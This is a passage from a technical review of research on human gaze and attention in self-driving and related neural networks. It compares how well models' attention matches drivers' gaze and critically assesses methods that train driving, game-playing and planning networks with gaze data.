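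For the transformers, the team had 32 maps to choose from, one for each attention head (a part of the network that computes its own set of weights). For Molmo, they had 784. They reported the head that best matched human gaze, choosing it on some pictures and scoring it on others, so the choice hardly inflated the numbers. But finding that one head out of 32 or 784 resembles gaze does not show that the caption depends on that head.

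### Changing the task

A centre map stays the same whatever people are trying to do. Zhang (2026) made use of this in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* by pairing the same photographs with two instructions. Ten people had searched each of 4,887 everyday scenes for an object such as a bottle or a stop sign, and ten others had viewed them for a memory test. Zhang gave two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, matching instructions and collected both the points given in their answers and their internal attention weights.

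When the target object was in the scene, the points Qwen gave for the search task correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people who were searching, but at only 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising the scene. The points it gave for the memory task correlated more with the gaze of memorisers (0.48) than with that of searchers (0.35). Neither centre bias nor a general tendency to pick out striking objects could produce this switch.

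| CC with people doing the same task | Qwen, named points | Gemma, named points | Qwen, attention weights | Gemma, attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, object present | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Searching, object absent | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Memorising, same scenes as the first row | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

Scenes without the object are the harder test, because the model has to work out where a bottle, for example, might be instead of simply finding it. The points it named still matched the searchers' gaze fairly well. For comparison, Zhang cites a correlation of 0.30 for DeepGaze II on these scenes and 0.54 for a model trained on this kind of search gaze. This match is the best evidence so far that a model can arrive at human-like priorities without gaze training, and it is relevant to driving, where people check side roads even when no car is there.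 Zhang suggests that such models could help automated cars watch the places where hazards may appear, but says the idea first needs testing on moving scenes.

The attention weights give weaker support. In the scenes without the object, Qwen's weights during search correlated at 0.21 with searchers' gaze and 0.15 with memorisers' gaze. Zhang also chose which layers to read by testing which ones best matched human gaze on 54 other pictures. A map made from the named points would resemble human gaze much more closely than one made from the weights.

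She could still borrow the design, however. A planner that takes a route command can process the same frame twice, once with "turn left" and once with "go straight". If its attention map under each command matched the gaze of drivers making that manoeuvre more closely than the gaze of drivers making the other, centre bias and bright objects would be poor explanations for the match. Suitable gaze data would be hard to find, since no two drivers encounter exactly the same traffic.

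### Overlap is not reliance

Zhang also noticed that when the object was missing, the reasoning Qwen generates before its answer often concluded that the object was absent and only then listed the places where it might have been. Zhang points out that such written reasoning may not reflect the actual computation. If it does, the places that closely matched human gaze played no part in the conclusion in those cases, whereas people search those places in order to decide. Qwen's points also showed almost no match with the order in which people looked.

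A map that resembles gaze may also contain too little information to drive by. In *See, Attend and Brake*, Aksoy, Yazıcı and Kasap (2020) trained one network to predict gaze and a second to decide from the predicted gaze map alone whether the car was braking. Unlike the other networks in this section, their gaze predictor was trained on gaze data, from BDD-A. The version whose maps matched gaze best, with a CC of 0.57, separated braking frames from others with an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. A version with a CC of 0.35 or less reached 0.54. Aksoy and colleagues think this is because maps one second apart look alike even when the car has started to brake. A gaze map also has the same bright spot on the car ahead whether or not its brake lights are on.

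These teams measured overlap with human gaze, which is informative when it exceeds what an average gaze map, an untrained network and a simple image formula can achieve. If the engineer's network passed all three comparisons at the crossing, she would have good evidence that it responds to the pedestrian's part of the image for reasons connected with its training. But it might still brake in exactly the same way if the pedestrian were erased from the frame. None of the teams tested for this by removing an object from a picture and checking whether the steering, the caption or the answer changed.

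## Training driving networks with gaze

If the engineer finds that her network ignores pedestrians, she can train a new version that learns from where people looked as well as from what they did. Researchers have incorporated gaze into the input image, the features inside the network, the loss that training reduces, and the written reasoning of a planner built on a language model.

Some of these designs need a gaze map for every frame while the car is driving. A driverless car has no human driver whose gaze could supply one, so a gaze predictor has to run alongside the driving network. Other designs use gaze only in training.

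The tests also differ. In an open-loop test, the network receives recorded frames and researchers compare its output with what the expert did. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and each of its outputs affects what the camera shows next. In the GTA V experiment, the networks that better predicted held-out driving had more collisions, which is a reason to prefer closed-loop tests.

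### Masking or sharpening the image

The simplest approach is to darken the parts of the image where people would not look. For *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents* (2019), Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues recorded the gaze of people driving in CARLA through a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. Each person drove for 18 minutes and the recordings total 2.7 hours, which implies nine people. The simulator supplies the exact point in the scene that the person is looking at, so its position in the car's camera image does not have to be estimated, as it does in DR(eye)VE.

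The team trained a gaze predictor on these recordings and applied it to a separate set of drives, 7.3 hours in total, by a rule-based program. The program receives the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians from the simulator and doesn't use the camera. The predicted maps therefore show where a person would probably have looked in the same scene, but not what the program's actions depended on.

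For an image *I* and a predicted gaze map *F*, the team made two kinds of masked image, where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel:

$$M_{\text{hard}} = I \odot F, \qquad M_{\text{soft}} = \lambda I + (1-\lambda)\, I \odot F$$

The hard mask turns everything outside the predicted gaze black, while the soft mask dims it to a fraction λ of its brightness. A third mask uses the average gaze map for every frame. The team trained one network design on each version of the image, and a second design with two branches, one for the raw image and one for the hard-masked image.

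| Input to the network | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 0.0153 | 0.0143 |
| Fixed mask | 0.0385 | 0.0381 |
| Hard mask | 0.0168 | 0.0146 |
| Soft mask | 0.0162 | 0.0142 |
| Raw and hard-masked images, two branches | 0.0114 | 0.0125 |

The errors combine steering, throttle, brake and speed, and each is an average over three training runs. The two-branch network reduced the absolute error by 25.5% and the squared error by 12.6%. Masking alone did not clearly reduce the error. The hard mask blacked out most of the image, yet the network that used it did almost as well as the one with the raw image. The fixed mask more than doubled the error. The predicted gaze evidently covered most of what a network needs to copy this program.

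Gaze may not fully explain the 25.5%. The gaze predictor processes several frames and the motion between them, whereas the driving network receives one frame and the car's current speed. The mask could therefore give the driving network information about movement that it doesn't otherwise get. The two-branch network also has a second set of convolutional layers, and the team did not test a version with the raw image in both branches. The test was open-loop, so none of these networks controlled a car.

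A design like this needs the gaze predictor in the car, and the predictor's mistakes are passed on to the driving network. If the predictor misses a pedestrian, a hard mask blacks her out. The risk is probably greatest when the car has to give way, because SCOUT and ViNet predicted gaze worst in those situations. The second branch offers some protection because it receives the raw image.

In *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention*, Xia, Kim and colleagues (2019) kept part of the image sharp instead of darkening the rest. Their network receives the whole frame shrunk from 1,280 × 720 pixels to 128 × 72, which corresponds to peripheral vision and reduces a pedestrian 100 pixels tall to 10. A gaze predictor trained on BDD-A uses the small frame to estimate where people would look, and the network also receives two sharp patches from those places.

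At first the team took the patches from the two brightest points of the predicted gaze map. These usually belonged to the same object, and the patches overlapped by 92% from one frame to the next. The team then tried drawing the places at random, with probabilities based on the predicted gaze $q_i$ at each point:

$$p_i = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

With *T* = 1, the patches follow the predicted gaze exactly, and a higher *T* spreads them more evenly. The overlap fell to 32% at *T* = 1, so the network received sharp views of more of the scene.

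The network predicted the car's speed one second ahead. Its average error was 9.6 km/h without sharp patches, 9.4 km/h with patches fixed at the centre, 9.1 km/h with the two brightest points and 8.5 km/h with random drawing. At speeds below 36 km/h, the improvement was larger in clips whose written explanation of the driver's action mentioned pedestrians or people. An error of 8.5 km/h is still large for a car approaching a crossing. This test was also open-loop, so the network did not steer.

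The patches also used computation efficiently. The team built a comparison network that used the same amount of computation to process a sharper version of the whole frame. It matched the gaze-guided network on two-second clips but did worse on all longer ones.

### Controlling dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off units with the same probability everywhere in the image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, made that probability depend on gaze. If *G* is the gaze map, scaled from 0 to 1, and *p* is the highest dropout rate, the probability of keeping a unit at position (*i*, *j*) is

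$$K(i,j) = 1 - p\,\big(1 - G(i,j)\big)$$

The team used *p* = 0.7. Units at the peak of the gaze map always stay on, units where *G* is 0.5 stay on 65% of the time, and units where nobody looks stay on 30%. For each position, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the unit if the number is less than *K*. The team applied this dropout after each of the first two convolutional layers of PilotNet.

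Networks normally run without dropout after training. The team instead kept using the gaze map while the network drove, but multiplied the features by *K* rather than switching units off at random. If the gaze predictor misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian's features therefore drop to 30% of their strength at each of the two layers. The method is close to a soft mask applied just inside the network, and it requires a gaze predictor in the car.

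The experiments used TORCS, a simulator with multi-lane roads. The team recorded four drives on each of five tracks and trained the driving network on six drives from two of those tracks. *Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by the same group, compared the method with a simpler one that gives the network a gaze-masked copy of the image as an extra input.

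| Result | No gaze | Gaze as extra input | Gaze-modulated dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering error, tracks used in training | 2.90° | 2.85° | 2.84° |
| Steering error, new tracks | 5.58° | 4.63° | 4.27° |
| Distance between infractions, with traffic | 0.40 km | 0.54 km | 0.61 km |
| Distance between infractions, empty road | 0.48 km | 0.67 km | 0.79 km |
| Successful overtaking | 67.6% | 85.2% | 88.9% |

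Gaze-modulated dropout reduced the steering error by 23.5% on new tracks but made almost no difference on familiar ones. The reduction over all tracks was 12.7%. Even without gaze data, a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image lowered the error on new tracks to 4.67°. In the closed-loop test, the distance between infractions rose by an average of 58.5% (52.5% with traffic and 64.6% without).

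This was useful early evidence because the networks drove, although a person told them when to overtake. Even the better network left its lane or hit something every 600 to 800 metres. Chen and colleagues do not report how many people drove for the recordings, how many test drives the averages include, or whether they trained each network more than once. They also chose the dropout rate for each method by its error over all five tracks, including the three meant to be new to the networks.

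Chen and colleagues also offer less variable steering as evidence that gaze helped. They ran each network many times on the same image with dropout switched on. On new tracks, the steering varied less with predicted gaze (a variance of 2.60 square degrees) than with ordinary dropout (4.36) at a similar average dropout rate. They interpret lower variance as greater familiarity with the scene, but it could also arise because the gaze-based method mostly switches off units that have little effect on steering.

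### Rewarding attention that matches gaze

Adding gaze to the loss removes the need for a predictor in the car. In *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers* (Koorathota, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a transformer receives one frame and predicts whether the driver is about to turn left or right. The network has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The training method multiplies each head's attention on every image patch by the gaze on that patch, adds up the results, and averages over all 144 heads to get an overlap *I*. The loss is then

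$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{turn}} + \frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{sigmoid}(I)}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the turn. The second becomes smaller as the overlap grows, and λ sets the balance between them.

On turns from DR(eye)VE, accuracy rose from 66.4% without gaze to 73.9% with a weight of λ = 0.8. It was 63.2% with λ = 0.01, 67.5% with 0.1 and 64.7% with 0.2, so two of the four weights lowered accuracy. Each figure is an average over ten splits of the data, but each test set had only 146 frames, so the gain of 7.5 percentage points amounts to about 11 frames. Koorathota and colleagues chose the best weight by its accuracy on the test frames, which favours the gaze method. An ordinary transformer with only five layers reached 70.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from the best gaze-trained network's accuracy.

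They also used a simulator in which ten people drove through varying amounts of fog. Gaze training raised accuracy from 65.1% to 67.9%, but the gain was statistically significant only in thick fog. A rule that guessed the turn from which side of the image drew more gaze was right 64.7% of the time, so on these roads the transformer without gaze training had learned little beyond what that rule captures. On DR(eye)VE, the same rule was right only half the time.

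When Koorathota and colleagues blacked out everything outside the area around the driver's gaze, accuracy on DR(eye)VE fell to 51.2%, about the same as guessing. Masking barely reduced performance for Makrigiorgos and colleagues, but they used predicted gaze from a simulator, and their network also received a route command. On real roads, some of the information a network needs to predict a turn is evidently in places the driver did not look at during that time.

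### How GABRIL makes its gaze mask

GABRIL, short for Gaze-Based Regularization in Imitation Learning, also adds gaze to the loss, but applies it to the activations of a convolutional network. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, designed it specifically to prevent causal confusion. The expert's gaze at frame *i* is a point $(x_i, y_i)$, and the method turns the points from the surrounding frames into a mask:

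$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\; \mathcal{N}\big([x_{i+j},\,y_{i+j}],\; \gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|} I\big)$$

As in the DR(eye)VE formula, each $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian spot centred on one gaze point. Here *I* is the identity matrix, which makes the spot equally wide in all directions. The spot for the current gaze point, *j* = 0, has full weight and a standard deviation of γ. Both α and β are below 1, so spots from earlier and later frames are fainter and wider. The team then rescales the mask to run from 0 to 1.

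In the driving experiment, α was 0.8, β was 0.99 and γ was 30. If the driver looked at the pedestrian five frames ago, that gaze spot has a weight of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and a standard deviation of 31.5 pixels. After ten frames the weight is 0.11. The fading imitates short-term visual memory, and the widening allows for objects that have moved. The mask includes later frames because people often look at something just before it becomes important. The team can include these frames because it prepares the masks after the drive.

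Unlike DR(eye)VE, which takes the maximum of the spots, GABRIL adds them up. Places where the driver's gaze rests become brighter, and points recorded during a saccade mostly fade away, but so do brief glances, such as one at a traffic light. GABRIL's spots are also much broader. The images are 320 pixels wide, so if γ is in pixels, a spot's standard deviation is about 9% of the width, compared with 0.7% in DR(eye)VE. A spot that size covers both the pedestrian and the stripes she is crossing, so training on it cannot make the network attend to one rather than the other.

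### The loss

Inside the network, an image encoder ψ turns the camera image *o* into features, and a second part, *f*, turns the features into an action. GABRIL makes a network map from the features with a fixed procedure, φ:

1. Take the absolute value of every activation in the encoder's last convolutional layer.
2. Average over the channels, which leaves one number per position.
3. Apply a softmax, which makes the values positive and makes them add up to one.
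4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The gaze loss is the average squared difference between this map and the gaze mask, over *N* frames with *M* pixels each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_i \big\lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \big\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GP}$$

The ordinary imitation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$, measures how far the network's actions are from the expert's. The gaze loss falls when activations are strong where the expert looked and weak elsewhere. After training, the network drives without a gaze map.

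It is unclear from the formula how strongly gaze influenced the driving network. Both maps have values between 0 and 1, so their average squared difference cannot exceed 1. Banayeeanzade and colleagues set λ to 10 for video games but 0.0001 for driving, so the gaze term adds at most 0.0001 to the driving network's total loss. Whether that is enough to change what the network learns depends on the size of the imitation loss, which they do not report.

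### A proof with two conditions

Banayeeanzade and colleagues motivate the loss with a proof. They divide the scene into causal factors *s*, such as the pedestrian, and misleading factors *t*, such as the brake light on the dashboard. A policy π (the rule by which the network turns images into actions) is robust if changing the misleading factors leaves its actions unchanged:

$$P(\pi(o)\mid do(s,t)) = P(\pi(o)\mid do(s,t'))$$

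The notation *do* means setting the factors deliberately, for example by switching the light on, instead of waiting for it to come on when the driver brakes.

According to the proposition, the policy is robust under two conditions. First, misleading factors must not affect the expert's gaze, so that $P(g\mid do(s,t)) = P(g\mid do(s,t'))$. Second, the network's map must equal the gaze mask, $g = \phi(\psi(o))$, and φ must be invertible, so the features can be fully recovered from the mask.

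The argument is short. The network's action is $f(\psi(o))$. If φ is invertible, the features are $\phi^{-1}(g)$, so the action is $f(\phi^{-1}(g))$ and depends only on gaze. Gaze doesn't change with the misleading factors, so the action doesn't either:

$$P(\pi(o)\mid do(s,t)) = P\big(f(\phi^{-1}(g))\mid do(s,t)\big) = P\big(f(\phi^{-1}(g))\mid do(s,t')\big) = P(\pi(o)\mid do(s,t'))$$

In the dashboard example, the driver looks at the pedestrian whether or not the light is on. A network whose features contained only the driver's gaze would have no information about the light, so it could not act on it.

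Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that the first condition does not always hold, because even experts can be distracted by things like billboards or the opposing traffic at a red light. To reduce this problem in their own data, they discarded every drive in which the person was distracted or drove badly.

The second condition cannot hold in a network that drives well. A driver looks at a traffic light in the same place whether it is red or green, so a network whose features contained only the gaze mask could not distinguish the two. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept that φ will not be invertible in practice, because they want features that carry more information than gaze does. The procedure also discards information. For example, averaging over channels gives the same map for many different sets of features.

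Without invertibility, the guarantee no longer holds. The extra information that lets the network distinguish red from green could also include a misleading cue in the area where the expert looked. In addition, the loss only weakens activations outside that area, and *f* can compensate for a weak activation with a large weight, so the brake light could still control the brakes while barely visible on the network's map.

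Robustness would not be enough anyway. A network that always outputs zero meets the definition perfectly, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out.

### What GABRIL achieved

The team's larger experiment tests the idea more directly than their driving experiment. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained networks on two versions of each game. In one version, the image also shows the player's previous action, which plays the same role as the brake light. They trained eight networks per method and game.

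Averaged over the games, GABRIL scored 13.0% higher than plain imitation on the normal version and 27.1% higher on the version with the misleading cue. Gaze-modulated dropout gained 9.6% and 17.9%. OREO, which hides random objects during training and uses no gaze, gained 13.0% and 11.3%. Gaze therefore helped most when the image contained an obvious false cue away from where people looked.

The networks were still not robust in the sense of the proposition, since GABRIL scored lower with the misleading cue in 14 of the 15 games. In *Demon Attack* its average score fell from 1,123 to 437, although the score for plain imitation fell by a similar proportion, from 734 to 263.

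For driving, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used Bench2Drive, a set of 44 driving tasks in CARLA. They selected the ten tasks that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion and recorded 20 drives for each, a total of 71 minutes, or about 21 seconds per drive. They trained one network per method and tested it in closed loop, on 40 routes from the training data and on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. They measured the driving score, which is the share of a route completed, reduced for each infraction.

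GABRIL improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on the familiar routes and 8.5% on the new ones. The 76% figure in the abstract means that GABRIL's gain over plain imitation was 76% larger than that of the next best method, the contrastive training of Biswas and colleagues. If GABRIL gained 8.2%, the other method gained about 4.7%, a difference of only 3.5 percentage points.

It is unclear whether the 8.2% is a difference in points or a percentage of the imitation network's score. One route that changes from complete failure to a perfect drive adds 2.5 points to the average of 40 routes. If the 8.2% is in points, three or four such routes would account for GABRIL's gain, and one or two for its lead over contrastive training. With one network per method, random variation in training could produce differences of that size.

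GABRIL trains much faster than the contrastive method because each image passes through the encoder only once. It also performed reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze data in the two Atari games where the team tested this. The engineer could therefore add a small amount of gaze data to a large existing collection of drives.

GABRIL's main limitation is that, according to Banayeeanzade and colleagues, it is not designed to prevent causal confusion from past frames. A network that receives several past frames can work out what the car has just been doing and simply continue. This probably caused the problem in the GTA V experiment.

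### Gaze in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from rewards instead of copying an expert. One could reward it for attending where people look, but Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, left gaze out of the reward. Their network gains 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 for a collision, with smaller penalties such as one for standing still. Gaze enters through an extra term in the loss:

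$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_\pi + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{KL} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{TTC}$$

$\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the network's attention weights and a predicted gaze map, and $\mathcal{L}_{TTC}$ trains the network to estimate the time to a collision. The gaze term applies only during the first 500 training steps. After that, the network can change what it attends to. Training requires a gaze predictor because the network keeps encountering new scenes with no recorded gaze. The trained network drives without the predictor.

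Twenty people supplied the gaze data by driving in CARLA with a virtual-reality headset for a total of 600 minutes. The networks controlled only the throttle and brake, while a conventional controller steered. The networks received images in which the simulator had already labelled every pixel as car, road, pedestrian and so on, which makes the task considerably easier than driving from a camera.

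The team trained five networks per method and tested them in closed loop. The table shows how often the car reached its goal without a collision.

| Method | Following a car: training town | Following a car: new town | Left turn: training town | Left turn: new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with gaze | 64% | 62% | 71% | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning without gaze | 35% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
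| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69% | 46% | 73% | 23% |

On left turns, networks trained with and without gaze did equally well in the town where they had trained, but in a new town the success rate of the network trained without gaze fell by more than half. Zhuang and colleagues believe, based on its attention map, that this network had learned to respond to the pavement instead of the oncoming cars.

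Results varied widely between networks. For car-following in the new town, the success rate with gaze was 62% ± 48 points. If that spread is the standard deviation over the five networks, it is close to the highest possible, so some networks must have succeeded nearly every time and others hardly ever.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested scenes in which parked or passing vehicles hide a pedestrian or another car. Among these scenes, the network without gaze did worst when a pedestrian walked out from behind cars, with a success rate of 21%. Gaze guidance raised this to 66%, and guidance from class activation maps, which involve no human gaze, raised it to 63%.

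### Visual focus in a language-model planner

Liu and colleagues' planner, FocusDrive, applies a related idea to a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Most such models refer to objects only in words, such as "a pedestrian on the right", but FocusDrive can also point to a patch of the image.

A language model writes by scoring every word in its vocabulary and choosing the next one according to those scores. FocusDrive adds the patches of the current image to the list of choices. If *h* is the model's internal state, $W_{\text{text}}$ holds a vector for every word and $P(I)$ a vector for every patch of image *I*, the scores are

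$$\ell = \begin{bmatrix} W_{\text{text}}\,h \\ P(I)\,h \end{bmatrix}$$

When the model chooses a patch, that patch's vector becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next. It first describes an object and points to it, then writes a short plan, such as slowing down, and finally lists eight positions for the car over the next four seconds.

The planner learns from objects that an annotator has marked, not from gaze, and it needs no gaze predictor in the car because it produces its own focus. Training has three stages. The model first learns to describe and point to objects in general. It then learns to write complete answers, with a focus only in scenes where one object helps explain the decision. In the last stage, it produces several answers for the same scene, and a benchmark called NAVSIM scores each path for collisions, comfort, progress and similar criteria. An answer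 with score $r_i$ receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the group, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

The score depends only on the path. If the model points to a parked van and still plans a safe stop for the pedestrian, training reinforces the whole answer, including the choice of the van. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its state after the second stage, and nothing else in the last stage favours the annotator's choice of object.

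Liu and colleagues report that FocusDrive planned better than a version that reasoned only in text. This result supports giving a planner explicit information about which objects matter, but it provides little evidence about gaze.

### How the experiments compare

The studies that used gaze to train a network differ widely in how much data they recorded, how many times they repeated the training and what task they trained the network to do.

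| Study | Where gaze enters | Gaze map needed while driving? | Gaze data | Training runs per method | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makrigiorgos and colleagues | Image mask | Yes | 2.7 hours | 3 | Open-loop |
| Xia and colleagues | Choice of sharp patches | Yes | BDD-A | Not reported | Open-loop, speed only |
| Chen and colleagues | Dropout | Yes | 20 drives | Not reported | Open-loop and closed-loop |
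| Koorathota and colleagues | Loss on attention weights | No | 728 real turns, about 6,000 simulated | 10 | Open-loop, turn direction only |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, driving | Loss on activations | No | 71 minutes | 1 | Closed-loop |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, Atari | Loss on activations | No | 1,160 minutes | 8 | Closed-loop |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Loss on attention weights | No | 600 minutes | 5 | Closed-loop, speed only |

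The 2019 results are mainly of historical interest, because the networks were small and two of the three teams never let them drive. The results still showed that predicted gaze can help a network copy driving it has not encountered before. Chen and colleagues found little or no benefit on familiar roads and a larger benefit on new ones, as Zhuang and colleagues did six years later. In GABRIL's driving test, by contrast, the gains were almost equal on familiar and new routes, but the new routes differed only in weather and lighting.

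The percentages in these papers should not be ranked against each other, because a 25.5% lower error in copying a program, a 58.5% longer distance between infractions and an 8.2% better driving score measure different things against different baselines. Closed-loop results matter most for the engineer's purpose. The spread in results among Zhuang and colleagues' five networks suggests that she should train several networks with gaze and several without before attributing any difference to gaze. Theirs is the only driving study here that reports both repeated training and a closed-loop test, but their networks did not have to steer or recognise a pedestrian from a camera image.

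## Whether closer agreement goes with better driving

Gaze training has improved some driving networks, but not necessarily because their attention matches human gaze more closely. Any sensible hint about where to look might help as much, or the improvement might be a side effect of the extra training. Testing these possibilities requires experiments that measure gaze agreement and driving in the same networks, or that replace gaze with something else. Biswas and colleagues did both, so their study provides the most direct evidence on this question for driving.

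### A loss based on blurring

Seven people drove in DReyeVR, a version of CARLA for a virtual-reality headset. Each drove up to five routes, the first only for practice. Motion sickness stopped three people from finishing and four recordings failed, which left 17 drives of about four minutes each, or roughly 70 minutes in all.

The team discarded saccades and pooled the remaining gaze points from the previous 15 seconds into one map, whereas a DR(eye)VE map covers one second. The map therefore still shows a traffic light that the driver checked ten seconds ago. The simulator records gaze as a point in the virtual world, so the team could mark the same point in all three of the network's camera images.

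They did not train a network from scratch. They fine-tuned Learning by Cheating, which means they continued training the finished network on new data. For each frame *x*, their method makes two altered copies. In $x_+$, it blurs everything except the places where the driver looked. In $x_-$, it blurs only those places. The loss compares how far each copy moves the network's internal features φ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_+)\rVert - \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_-)\rVert + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

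The loss reaches zero when blurring the places the driver looked at changes the features by at least α more than blurring everything else does. Suppose α is 1 and the driver looked at a pedestrian. If blurring the pedestrian changes the features by 0.8 and blurring the rest of the street changes them by 0.5, the loss is 0.5 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.7. Training lowers the loss by making the network more sensitive to the pedestrian or less sensitive to the rest of the street.

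The gaze loss doesn't depend on what the car does, so a network that sped up whenever it detected a pedestrian could have a gaze loss of zero. The team therefore added 0.1 times the gaze loss to the ordinary imitation loss in most versions.

### Six versions of one network

The team tested each version on Longest6, a set of 36 routes in six simulated towns. They also made blur-based maps for each version and measured how much the maps overlapped with the drivers' gaze (IoU). This measurement favours the gaze-trained versions, because their training used the same kind of blur. The team doesn't report holding out any human drives for the measurement, so some versions may have been scored on scenes they were trained on.

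| Version | Drives used in training | Driving score | Overlap with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | Rule-based program | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Gaze loss alone | Human | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Imitation and gaze | Human | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Imitation alone | Program and human | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Imitation and gaze | Program and human | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Imitation and synthetic gaze | Rule-based program | 10.76 | 0.13 |

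Of these six versions, the one that overlapped most with human gaze drove worst. It scored 0.42 out of 100, which means it could hardly drive. The best-driving version matched gaze no better than the network the team started with.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that training on only 70 minutes of human driving made the network forget much of what it had learned from about 600 minutes of the program's driving. The third row supports this, because the score stayed below 7.01 even when the network also learned from the drivers' actions. Forgetting may not fully explain the 0.42, though, since that version had no training signal about the right action.

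The fairest test of gaze compares the two versions trained on both sets of drives, which differ only in the gaze loss. Adding that loss raised the driving score from 7.81 to 9.61 and the overlap from 0.12 to 0.18, so driving and agreement improved together. But the gain of 1.8 points is small. If one of the 36 routes changed from complete failure to a perfect drive, the average would rise by 2.8 points. The team reports no repeated training runs or margins of error.

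Across all six versions, driving score and overlap correlate at −0.73, or −0.36 excluding the version trained on the gaze loss alone. Six closely related networks are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a positive one among them.

### Why the synthetic gaze may have worked better

A short set of rules generated the synthetic gaze. The probability that the gaze stays on the same object starts at 0.99 and falls by 0.01 at each half-second step. When the gaze moves, it goes to the most important object in view with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise to one of the others at random. From most to least important, the objects are the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian, a stop sign, a traffic light, the vanishing point, and an oncoming vehicle.

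At those probabilities, about half of the fixations would last more than 5.5 seconds if the object stayed in view, whereas most human fixations last 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. The synthetic gaze is therefore more like a list of objects the researchers considered important, presented one or two at a time, than an imitation of how a driver's eyes move.

Biswas and colleagues think synthetic gaze worked better than human gaze because it is less noisy. Both are proxies for the causes of good driving, but synthetic gaze almost always falls on something relevant, while people also look at irrelevant things. A real car could not generate synthetic gaze as accurately, because the rules that produce it use the simulator's exact record of what each object is and where it is.

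The program's drives, rather than the synthetic gaze, may account for the extra 1.15 points. The synthetic-gaze version learned from the program's driving, whereas the 9.61 version also learned from human driving, and training on human driving alone had lowered the score. The team did not test this explanation by fine-tuning a version on the program's drives without synthetic gaze.

Real gaze is not always the weaker signal. *GazeAct* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, reports that real human gaze gave the best results of the sources it compared. The weight of the gaze term also mattered a great deal. On four tasks such as putting a cup on a plate, the average score was 64 without gaze, 77 with a weight of 0.001, and 38 with a weight of 10. A heavier weight should push a network's map closer to gaze, so this looks like a milder case of what happened with the gaze loss alone.

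### A weak starting network

All six driving scores are very low. A network that fails most of its routes may fail for reasons unrelated to attention, which a better-aimed map would not fix. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that Learning by Cheating was no longer a leading network, but they kept it partly because newer ones need about a hundred times more data. Transfuser, one of the stronger networks, scored only 0.53 when trained on about as much data as Learning by Cheating.

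Newer networks also have workarounds that would have hidden the problem the team wanted to study. Transfuser, for example, makes the car creep forward if it has not moved for 55 seconds, so the car will leave a green light whether or not the network has detected the light.

After gaze training, the example maps show more weight on traffic lights and the road just ahead, but the team doesn't report whether the network made fewer errors at traffic lights than it originally did. Fewer such errors would have been better evidence of less causal confusion than a higher overall score.

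The loss also rewards the network for reacting less to anything the driver didn't fixate, including lane markings the driver was following with peripheral vision. The team accepts that their method ignores information drivers gather this way, and that some influences on driving, such as lighting, have no particular place in the image to look at or blur.

### Replacing gaze with motion

In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), Saran, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to play 20 Atari games and tried several substitutes for gaze. Their gaze loss is the KL divergence between the gaze map and the activations of the last convolutional layer.

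The researchers then replaced the gaze maps with motion maps, which mark what changed between the first and last of four consecutive frames. With 15 minutes of recorded play, motion maps raised the average score by 134% and gaze maps by 161%. With 300 minutes, the gains were 213% and 344%. A caption in the paper describes the gains from motion maps as minimal, but these scores don't support that.

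Much of the difference comes from one game, *Centipede*, where gaze raised the score by 4,460% with 300 minutes of data and motion raised it by 1,894%. Across the other games included in both averages, gaze and motion each raised scores by 108% on average with 300 minutes of data. With 15 minutes, gaze raised them by 131% and motion by 112%. In *Freeway*, gaze, motion and gaze-modulated dropout all produced the same score, 21.3, which suggests that the networks had learned the same simple way of playing.

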